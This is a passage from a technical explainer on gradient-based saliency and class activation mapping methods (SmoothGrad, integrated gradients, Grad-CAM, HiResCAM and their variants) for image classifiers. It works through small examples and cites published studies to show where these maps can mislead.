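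Baehrens and colleagues had the same problem with points in the middle of a cluster, where the class probability peaked and the gradient was therefore zero. They suggested looking at second derivatives, which show the direction in which the probability falls. This works at a peak but not on a plateau, such as $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, where the second derivative is also zero.

### Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation

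*Gradient times input* multiplies each slope by the value of its input:

$$A_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, gradient times input is the amount that feature $i$ adds to the score. In a ReLU network without constant terms (biases), doubling the input doubles the score, and the attributions add up to exactly the score. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a proof that in such networks two other popular methods, DeepLIFT and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, reduce to gradient times input.

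*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes gradient times input as a possible remedy for saturation. But it cannot help where the gradient is exactly zero. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, it gives $2 \times 0 = 0$. Multiplying by the input also makes features of the image appear in the map. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge between black and white can appear in the result even if the gradients have no edge there, and that a black ball can never be highlighted if black has the value 0.

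*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation by collecting slopes along a path. It starts at a *baseline* $\bar{x}$, a reference input such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

For $\min(x, 1)$ with baseline 0 and input 2, the path consists of the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This equals the change in output from the baseline to the input, and the attributions of all features always add up to that change.

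The attribution depends on the baseline. If the baseline is 3 instead of 0, the path stays on the plateau and the attribution is 0, which is also correct in its way, since lowering $x$ from 3 to 2 doesn't change the output. With a black baseline, the black ball again gets zero attribution, because any pixel equal to the baseline does. In practice, software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at a few dozen images on the path, each of which needs its own backward pass.

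*Guided Backpropagation* aims at the noise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it as a variant of an earlier method for visualising what a network's layers detect. It changes how the backward pass treats each ReLU. Let $a$ be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ on if $a$ was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires $R$ itself to be positive:

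$$R_{\text{below}} = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[a > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

Each indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Dropping the negative signals at every layer leaves sharp drawings of outlines and textures, but the result is no longer the slope of anything. For inputs above zero, two small networks can both compute $\min(x, 1)$:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

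At $x = 2$, Guided Backpropagation gives 1 for the network on the left, because it discards the negative signal that should have cancelled the positive one, and 0 for the network on the right. At $x = 0.5$, where the true slope is 1, it again gives 1 for the left network and 0 for the right. The output therefore depends on how a network implements the function, even when every prediction is identical. Adebayo and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

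### SmoothGrad

If slopes fluctuate from one point to the next, an average over nearby points should be steadier. Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed averaging gradients over a small box around each point, to even out the effect of odd training examples. Smilkov and colleagues turned averaging into a standard tool for images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph $n$ times, computes a gradient map $M_c$ for each noisy copy, and averages:

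$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian and drawn independently for every pixel and colour channel. Smilkov and colleagues found that a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the image's range of pixel values (about 26 to 51 on a scale from 0 to 255) worked well for Inception, though the best level varied from image to image. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference, and a SmoothGrad map with 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain one. The same averaging also works with integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation.

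The order of averaging and taking absolute values matters. If two noisy copies give slopes of +3 and −1, averaging them first gives 1, and fluctuations of opposite sign partly cancel. Taking absolute values first would give an average of 2 and keep much of the noise.

The original evidence for SmoothGrad is visual. Smilkov and colleagues judged its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients on a random sample of 200 images, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background. Guided Backpropagation often failed on those images, although it drew the sharpest maps on others. For photographs with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, they subtracted one class's map from the other's and found that SmoothGrad separated the objects best.

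Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that there was no known correct answer to score the maps against. Coherence measures whether a map is plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but a map that highlighted only the object would be wrong if the network relied on the background. They also acknowledged that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

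SmoothGrad does have a precise mathematical meaning. The average of the slopes equals the slope of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big] = \nabla \, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[S_c(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a blurred model, whose score for an image is the original model's average score over noisy copies. With enough copies, a SmoothGrad map is therefore an ordinary gradient map of the blurred model rather than the original. How much this matters depends on how much the two models differ, which an analyst can check by running the original classifier on the noisy copies. If it still classifies nearly all of them as a dog, the blurred model is a reasonable substitute for the original.

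SmoothGrad helps with saturation only when the noise is large enough. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, a noisy copy has a slope of 1 if the noise is below −1 and a slope of 0 otherwise. With a standard deviation of 1, the noise falls below −1 with probability 0.16, so SmoothGrad gives about 0.16 on average. A run with 50 copies would typically give a value between 0.11 and 0.21. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the expected value falls to 0.00003, and the feature still looks dark on the map.

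A drawback of adding more noise is that it produces inputs the network never saw in training. For a pure white pixel, half of the noisy copies are brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range values, puts their share at up to 12.6%, and adjusts the sampling to avoid them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends keeping every noisy copy within the valid range, and notes that SmoothGrad's attributions are slightly less local than those of the plain gradient.

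Two variants change how the slopes combine. SmoothGrad-squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_i)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(M_c(x+\varepsilon_i) - \hat{M}_c(x)\big)^2$$

SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of the ordinary SmoothGrad value. Both have scored better than plain SmoothGrad in tests that remove pixels, but they measure something different. VarGrad highlights inputs whose effect on the output varies between noisy copies of the image. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every copy, so VarGrad gives zero to every feature, including the most important one. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the weights and the image.

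| Method | Result for $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 3 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 or 1, depending on the wiring |
| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 1 | about 0.16 |
| SmoothGrad-squared, standard deviation 1 | about 0.16 |
| VarGrad, standard deviation 1 | about 0.13 |

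### Changing the gradient without changing the probabilities

All these methods assume that the slopes of a class score reflect how the network tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that they need not. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every class score. The probabilities stay exactly as they were, because the extra factor cancels:

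$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}} = P_c(x)$$

But the gradient of each score becomes $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. If $g$ is 1,000 times the brightness of one corner pixel, that pixel will dominate the map for every photograph, even though $g$ has no influence on any probability. SmoothGrad does not help, because the gradient of $g$ is the same in every noisy copy of the photograph.

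One reply is to differentiate something in which $g$ cancels, such as the difference between two class scores or the class probability, as Baehrens and colleagues did in 2009. The result then depends on other classes' scores, which Simonyan and colleagues wanted to avoid. Using the probability also works poorly for confident predictions, because its slopes are close to 0 when it is close to 1. Srinivas and Fleuret add that a similar trick works on a network's training loss, even though the loss depends only on the probabilities. Adding a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 radians per unit of input changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

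Nobody adds such functions to an ordinary network, and its gradient maps do roughly follow objects. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why, given that the training loss does not penalise an arbitrary $g$. They propose that a network's scores also contain a rough model of what images in each class look like. If $e^{S_c(x)}$ is proportional to how common the image $x$ is within class $c$, the gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of that class. These changes need not help distinguish the class from others. For example, fur makes a picture more typical of a dog but does not help distinguish a dog from a wolf.

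To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was trained normally, one with an extra term that improved its hidden model of the images, one with a term that worsened it, and one with a penalty on large gradients, which turned out to improve the hidden model too. They then used each network's gradients to find the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured how much accuracy remained. The two networks with improved hidden models kept the most accuracy, and the one with the worsened model kept the least.

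Those networks might have tolerated altered pixels better, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test with the ordinary network making all the predictions. The gradients of the two improved networks still identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network's gradient is the best record of what the network uses. Srinivas and Fleuret advise either not explaining classifiers by the gradients of class scores, or doing so only for networks trained in one of the two improved ways. The ordinary network's accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 76.6% for the network trained with the slope penalty and 72.2% for the one trained with the other term.

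### Highlights where the evidence might have been

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested whether pixels with steeper slopes matter more. They ranked the pixels of every image by slope, made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked ones, and trained a new network on each. If the ranking is right, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

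For a simple network on photographs of house numbers, the top-ranked pixels were more useful, but on images of clothing, the ranking did no better than a random one. For standard ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the ranking was worse than random when the datasets kept fewer than 40% of the pixels. In those cases, the pixels with the smallest slopes predicted the class better than those with the largest. This test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, which is plausible but hard to verify.

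Shah and colleagues built a dataset where they knew which part of each image mattered. One half of the image, top or bottom, held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other half held the same meaningless square pattern in every image. The digit was at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted the square as well as the digit. When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the maps highlighted only the digit.

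Shah and colleagues use the term *feature leakage* when the map for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. This can happen in a linear model. Suppose each input has two slots, one holding +1 or −1 and the other holding 0, and the model adds them up. For the input (1, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), so the slot holding 0 looks as important as the slot holding 1. Shah and colleagues proved that the same can happen in very wide networks with one hidden layer, which are flexible enough to tell the slots apart. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation also showed feature leakage on the digit images, as did occlusion, which uses no gradients.

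These gradients are right in the sense that drawing part of a digit in the empty half would change the score, and a gradient measures the effect of such changes. Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but they object to how people read the map, because a viewer who sees the square lit up will conclude that the network used it. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects that gradient methods do not directly measure how regions of an image affect the output. Innani and colleagues warn that in pathology the gradients also vary with the scanner and the stain. Both papers still list gradient methods among current tools.

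The leakage largely disappeared in networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, which uses images slightly altered to fool the network. In the pixel-ranking test on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the pixels kept, the top-ranked pixels outperformed the bottom-ranked ones by about 15 percentage points for three adversarially trained networks. For the standard versions, the difference was between −5 and 2 points.

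Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which carries none, and prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely in the signal. Changing the distractor does not change this classifier's output, so its gradients there are zero. Their experiments suggest that networks trained to withstand small changes to the input come closer to this ideal. The blurred model behind SmoothGrad is also less sensitive to small changes, which may be why its maps look cleaner.

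This account supports using gradient maps for some networks, but it also limits what we can conclude from a clean map. The signal includes anything that predicts the label, so if a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray correlates with the disease, the best possible classifier would use it and the map should highlight it. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images in Shah and colleagues' experiments. And a hospital learns little about its existing classifier from the gradients of a retrained one.

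## Grad-CAM and the regions it can wrongly highlight

Saliency maps computed from pixel gradients are noisy, and for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two classes can look almost the same. Grad-CAM reduces both problems by using the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, whose cells respond to whole patterns but still correspond to places in the photograph.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

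Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM, for networks that end in *global average pooling*, the step that replaces each of the last feature maps by its average. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages. Leaving out a constant term,

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\right)$$

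Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells in a map, and $w_k^c$ is the network's weight on map $k$ for class $c$. The right-hand side reorders the addition so that the inner sum is one cell's contribution, and the class score is the average of these contributions. CAM draws them as a heat map. Suppose one feature map responds to pointed ears and has weight 2 for "cat", while another responds to wheels and has weight −1. A cell with an ear activation of 3 and a wheel activation of 1 contributes $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$.

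The maps differ by class even for the same photograph. Zhou and colleagues found that, for a picture of a domed building, the "dome" map covered the round upper part and the "palace" map covered the flat lower part.

Rebuilding a network to work with CAM can reduce accuracy much more than it did for VGG-16. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the share of images whose top prediction was wrong rose from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%.

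Grad-CAM replaces the weights $w_k^c$ with numbers that any network with convolutional layers can supply:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Run backpropagation from the class score to that layer. Every cell of every feature map gets a slope.
3. Average the slopes of each feature map into a single weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results.
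5. Keep the positive values and set the negative ones to zero.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, filling in values between the cells smoothly, and colour it.

Steps 3 to 5 in symbols are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes. Without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less well.

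CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM. In a network with global average pooling, raising any cell of map $k$ by 1 raises the class score by $w_k^c / Z$, so the average slope over the map is also $w_k^c / Z$. Grad-CAM's weighted sum is therefore CAM's map divided by $Z$, and this constant disappears when the software rescales the map for display.

The output in step 2 can also be something other than a class score, such as the probability of a caption. When a captioning network described a man and a pizza but left out a woman nearby, Grad-CAM highlighted the man and the pizza but not the woman. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the regions that count against a class. Removing what is in those regions should make the network more confident in that class.

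*Guided Grad-CAM* adds fine detail to the Grad-CAM map by enlarging it and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map of the same image. For example, Grad-CAM can show that the network's evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but its map is too coarse to show the stripes. Guided Backpropagation shows the stripes but also the dog next to the cat. Multiplying the two maps keeps the stripes and removes most of the dog. However, the fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation and has the same weaknesses.

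### The original experiments

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether the maps locate objects. In the *pointing game*, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the named object. They drew maps for the network's top five guesses, and if a guessed object was absent from the image, they counted a hit when its map stayed below a brightness threshold. Grad-CAM succeeded in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, a method that passes probabilities down from the output through the layers.

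The Grad-CAM paper also tested whether people could tell which class a map was about. For photographs containing two kinds of object, 43 online workers saw a map drawn for one of them and had to say which it was. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so the workers learned little or nothing about the class from the Guided Backpropagation maps, and only a modest amount from the Guided Grad-CAM maps.

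In another study, 54 workers compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The workers saw one map from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, with +1 meaning that VGG-16 seemed slightly more reliable. The average was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation, so workers favoured VGG-16 with either tool. They could judge only by how the maps looked, so the ratings measure plausibility.

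To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with occlusion over 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 means the same ranking of regions and 0 means unrelated rankings. Guided Grad-CAM agreed better with occlusion, but still weakly. This comparison and both studies with workers tested Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain coarse map that most people now use.

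In the best-known diagnosis made with Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search but worse on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was misclassifying female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained. The new network was more accurate on the balanced test set, and its maps highlighted more relevant regions.

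This is stronger evidence than a good-looking map, because the researchers acted on what they saw and the network improved. But it is only one case, and counting the men and women in the training pictures would have exposed the same problem.

A further experiment used a picture of a cat and a dog, imperceptibly altered so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with 99.99% confidence. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the two animals, although the network now assigned both classes almost zero probability. Selvaraju and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness. It also means that a sensible map for a class is not evidence that the network predicts that class.

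### One weight for a whole feature map

Averaging the slopes in step 3 assumes that the rest of the network treats all cells of a feature map alike. Global average pooling guarantees this, but if the feature maps go straight into a fully connected layer, every cell has its own weight. So an ear pattern in one corner may raise the score while the same pattern in another corner lowers it or has no effect.

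Consider a network with a single feature map of two by two cells and a class score equal to the top-left cell:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = A_{11} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The average slope is $\alpha = 1/4$, so Grad-CAM gives

$$0.25 \times \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

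The map is brightest in the bottom-right cell, which has no influence on the score at all.

A second network has the same feature map, but its score is the average of the four cells. That average is also 1, every slope is 0.25, and Grad-CAM gives the same map. This time the map is correct, because the bottom-right cell contributes 0.75 of the score. Two networks can therefore use an image differently and still have identical Grad-CAM maps.

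Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed a remedy. Their method, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging and multiplies each cell by its own slope:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}$$

For the first network this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \times 1 & 0 \times 0 \\ 0 \times 0 & 0 \times 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

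HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels. When the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the feature-map values plus a constant. The gradients are the weights in that sum, so HiResCAM's values are guaranteed to be the terms the network adds up.

Other networks have no such guarantee. In a network with several fully connected layers, the score can saturate. Its gradient at a decisive cell is then zero, so HiResCAM leaves that cell dark. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient method that could guarantee correct locations for every network and layer. They recommend using CAM with a network that ends in pooling, or HiResCAM with one that ends in a single fully connected layer.

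The flaw in the two-by-two example does not appear at the last convolutional layer of ResNet, DenseNet or GoogLeNet, which are among the most common image networks. All three end in global average pooling, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map at that layer. Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet and DenseNet without the pooling to compare Grad-CAM with HiResCAM.

On those versions, they measured how far each map was from the locations the network had used. The distance was zero for HiResCAM and above zero for Grad-CAM in all 20 object classes. HiResCAM's zero follows from the proof, since its own formula defines the correct answer here, but Grad-CAM's distances show that its error occurs in trained networks as well as in invented examples.

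Draelos and Carin also showed 42 online workers pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for 250 combinations of image and class. For most classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM map larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, they called the Grad-CAM map larger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM map 14%. For potted plants, however, the HiResCAM maps were usually larger, and one showed that the network had used much more of the scene than the plant.

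People would probably prefer Grad-CAM's maps, even though it is the less accurate method. Its maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object cannot measure whether an explanation is correct, because the network may have relied on the background. Their argument also applies to the pointing game, the test on which Grad-CAM's reputation was originally based.

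### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied the flaw in networks that cannot use a known region of the image. They began with a theorem about a small network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. The weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so that half cannot affect the score. All other weights are random, as they are before training. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value at any cell is at least a positive number that grows with the brightness of the image patch beneath it. On average, Grad-CAM therefore highlights whatever is not black, including things in the half that cannot affect the score.

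Part of this comes from step 5. With random weights, the weighted sum at a cell is as likely to be negative as positive. Because step 5 replaces negative sums with zero, the cell's average over many random networks is positive, though its value may still be zero in any one of them. The theorem does not cover trained networks, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore trained a network with a blind region, using a version of VGG-16 whose last feature maps have 14 by 14 cells. They permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of cells to the next layer, so nothing in the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could influence the output. The network was still a reasonable classifier. Its top prediction on ImageNet was correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the blind region.

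The test images had one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind part. For 100 of them, Taimeskhanov and colleagues joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another. They made 100 more with an image generator, using prompts that asked for one animal stacked on top of another. They then measured how much of each map lay in the blind region:

$$\mu = 100 \times \frac{\lVert \text{map in the bottom 54 rows} \rVert}{\lVert \text{whole map} \rVert}$$

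Any $\mu$ above zero is an error, but $\mu$ is not a simple percentage of the heat, because the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared values. An evenly bright map would score $100 \times \sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49. A score of 22 means about 5% of the map's squared brightness lies in the blind region.

The table also includes Opti-CAM, which the same researchers added in a 2025 summary, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*.

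| Method | How it weights the feature maps | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Each cell by its own slope | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | By the network's confidence when the map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | By the fall in the class score when the map is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | By the average slope | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | By an average slope in which active cells count more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
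| Grad-CAM++ | By a weighted average of the positive slopes | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | By a search for the best weights for each image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | By the main pattern of variation in the maps, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Every method except HiResCAM gives each feature map a single weight, and all of these methods highlighted the blind region. How they compute the weight makes little difference here. In the two-by-two example, Ablation-CAM would remove the whole feature map, which lowers the score from 1 to 0, so it would give the map full weight and again make the bottom-right cell the brightest. Eigen-CAM does worst because it doesn't use the layers after the feature maps, where the blindness arises.

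HiResCAM scores zero by construction, since the cells behind the wall have slopes of zero. The test was hard for the other methods because the second animal was exactly in the region the network could not use, so the feature maps that respond to that animal were active there. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM can highlight such a region in a working network, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary networks. It cannot happen at the last layer of a network that ends in pooling. Scores also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 13 for Grad-CAM on the joined photographs.

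### Low resolution and the choice of layer

The blind network also shows that a cell corresponds only loosely to a place in the image. The network kept its weights for the top five rows of cells, which cover roughly the top 80 rows of pixels when software enlarges the map. But each cell responds to a much larger area than the square it covers, and those five rows can respond to pixels as far down as row 170. HiResCAM correctly leaves the blind region dark, but it also leaves dark most of the band between rows 80 and 170, where pixels can affect the score. Its guarantee applies to cells of the feature map, and every method in this family maps cells to pixels only approximately.

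The maps are also coarse. Selvaraju and colleagues used networks whose last convolutional layers had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. GoogLeNet has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging such a map produces smooth blobs but adds no information. If a network relied on a hospital's 10-pixel-wide mark in the corner of an X-ray, the blob would be several times wider than the mark and could also cover the tissue beside it.

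Changing the network can produce finer maps. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, which increased its final maps from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells. Boxes drawn from the new maps were wrong for 43.0% of images, compared with 49.3% for the original. However, the network's top prediction was wrong more often, for 35.0% of images instead of 31.9%.

Another way to get a finer map is to use an earlier layer, where the cells are smaller. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps became steadily worse with progressively earlier layers, whose filters respond to local patterns such as edges instead of whole objects. The averaging flaw affects even a ResNet in those layers, because other convolutional layers lie between the feature maps and the pooling, so the slopes within a map are no longer equal.

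*LayerCAM* was designed for earlier layers. It multiplies each cell by its own slope if that slope is positive and by zero otherwise, and can then combine the maps from several layers. In the two-by-two example it gives the same correct answer as HiResCAM. *Augmented Grad-CAM* uses the last layer but runs Grad-CAM on shifted, rotated or otherwise transformed copies of the image and merges the coarse maps into a finer one. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on this family of methods in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*. They warn that a sharper map isn't necessarily a better explanation, since it may only show the wrong evidence in more detail.

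### What supports the newer variants

Most variants in the review address a specific criticism of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ aims to cover several objects of the same class in one image, where Grad-CAM may mark only one. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM avoid gradients, which can be noisy or vanish when the output saturates. But they have to run the network again for every feature map, so a layer with 512 maps needs about 512 extra runs. Cluster-CAM reduces the number of runs by grouping similar maps. ShapleyCAM derives its weights from the Shapley values behind SHAP, using both the gradients and how fast they change.

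*Finer-CAM* explains the difference between the scores of two classes, so its map highlights the features that distinguish them. An ordinary map for one species of bird also highlights features it shares with similar species, such as a beak. Taking the difference also cancels any function added equally to every class score. The result depends on which second class the analyst chooses.

The evidence for these variants consists mainly of scores for how much the network's confidence changes when highlighted pixels are hidden or revealed, or for how well a map overlaps with an object. According to Eshghi and colleagues, scores from different papers are not comparable because the papers use different layers, thresholds and ways of hiding pixels, and their review does not rank the methods overall. Even under one shared protocol, newer methods did not consistently beat older ones.

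Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, propose ADAPT-CAM, a typical recent variant of Grad-CAM. It gives less weight to feature maps whose gradients change quickly and more to those that contribute most, and it sets its parameters separately for each image. They tested it on 500 ImageNet photographs with four networks and on 500 photographs of flowers with two. It had the best average on all four of their scores for every ImageNet network. The ranking of the older methods varied by network, so a method that does best on one network may be a poor choice for another. On the score computed by adding pixels back, for example, Grad-CAM++ beat Score-CAM on a DenseNet but lost to it on a ResNet.

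ADAPT-CAM calculates its weights from the gradients at individual cells, but it still multiplies each whole feature map by one number, so it can make the same error as Grad-CAM in a network without pooling. In a network with pooling, Grad-CAM at the last feature maps already divides the class score exactly among the cells, apart from the negative values it drops. A variant that produces a different map there no longer divides the score exactly, so its better evaluation scores must reflect some other property of the map.

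### Transformers and image-text models

A *vision transformer* (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token, instead of computing convolutional feature maps. Layers of *attention* then update each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. A standard ViT adds a class token, which collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses only that token.

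To use Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, an analyst has to find a substitute for the feature maps. ViT-B/16, a common model, divides a standard photograph into 14 by 14 patches and represents each patch as a token of 768 numbers, alongside a class token of the same length. The analyst can drop the class token, arrange the other 196 tokens in a grid, and treat each of the 768 positions as a feature map. But the analyst also has to choose where in each layer to read the tokens, whether to use the attention weights as maps instead, and whether to take the gradients from the class token or the patches.

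Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible combinations for this one model. They drew maps for many of these combinations, all from a single photograph of a terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of a correct map. Maps from the middle layers often looked more sensible than those from the last. Gradient-weighted maps from the last layer could be nearly blank, because the classifier does not use that layer's patch tokens and their gradients vanish. Wall and colleagues do not say which version is right.

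They also examined 175 papers from major computer vision and machine learning venues that had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers. Of these, 101 (58%) cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing. Only 26 justified their version or named an earlier paper whose version they followed. Without such details, a reader can't reproduce the map or rule out that the researchers picked the most attractive of a hundred maps.

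This problem also affects comparisons between methods. In their transformer tests, Sahar and colleagues used the patch tokens from the last block's output, where Wall and colleagues warn that the gradients can vanish. Grad-CAM's poor scores in those tests may partly reflect the choice of layer.

Image-text models add another choice, the wording of the text. CLIP, for example, scores how well a picture matches a sentence, and a map can explain that score instead of a class score. Score-CAM is slow on CLIP because the model has thousands of feature maps. *gScoreCAM* uses gradients to pick the most promising ones and runs Score-CAM only on those, which takes about an eighth of the time. Eshghi and colleagues point out that the map still depends on how the user phrases the sentence.

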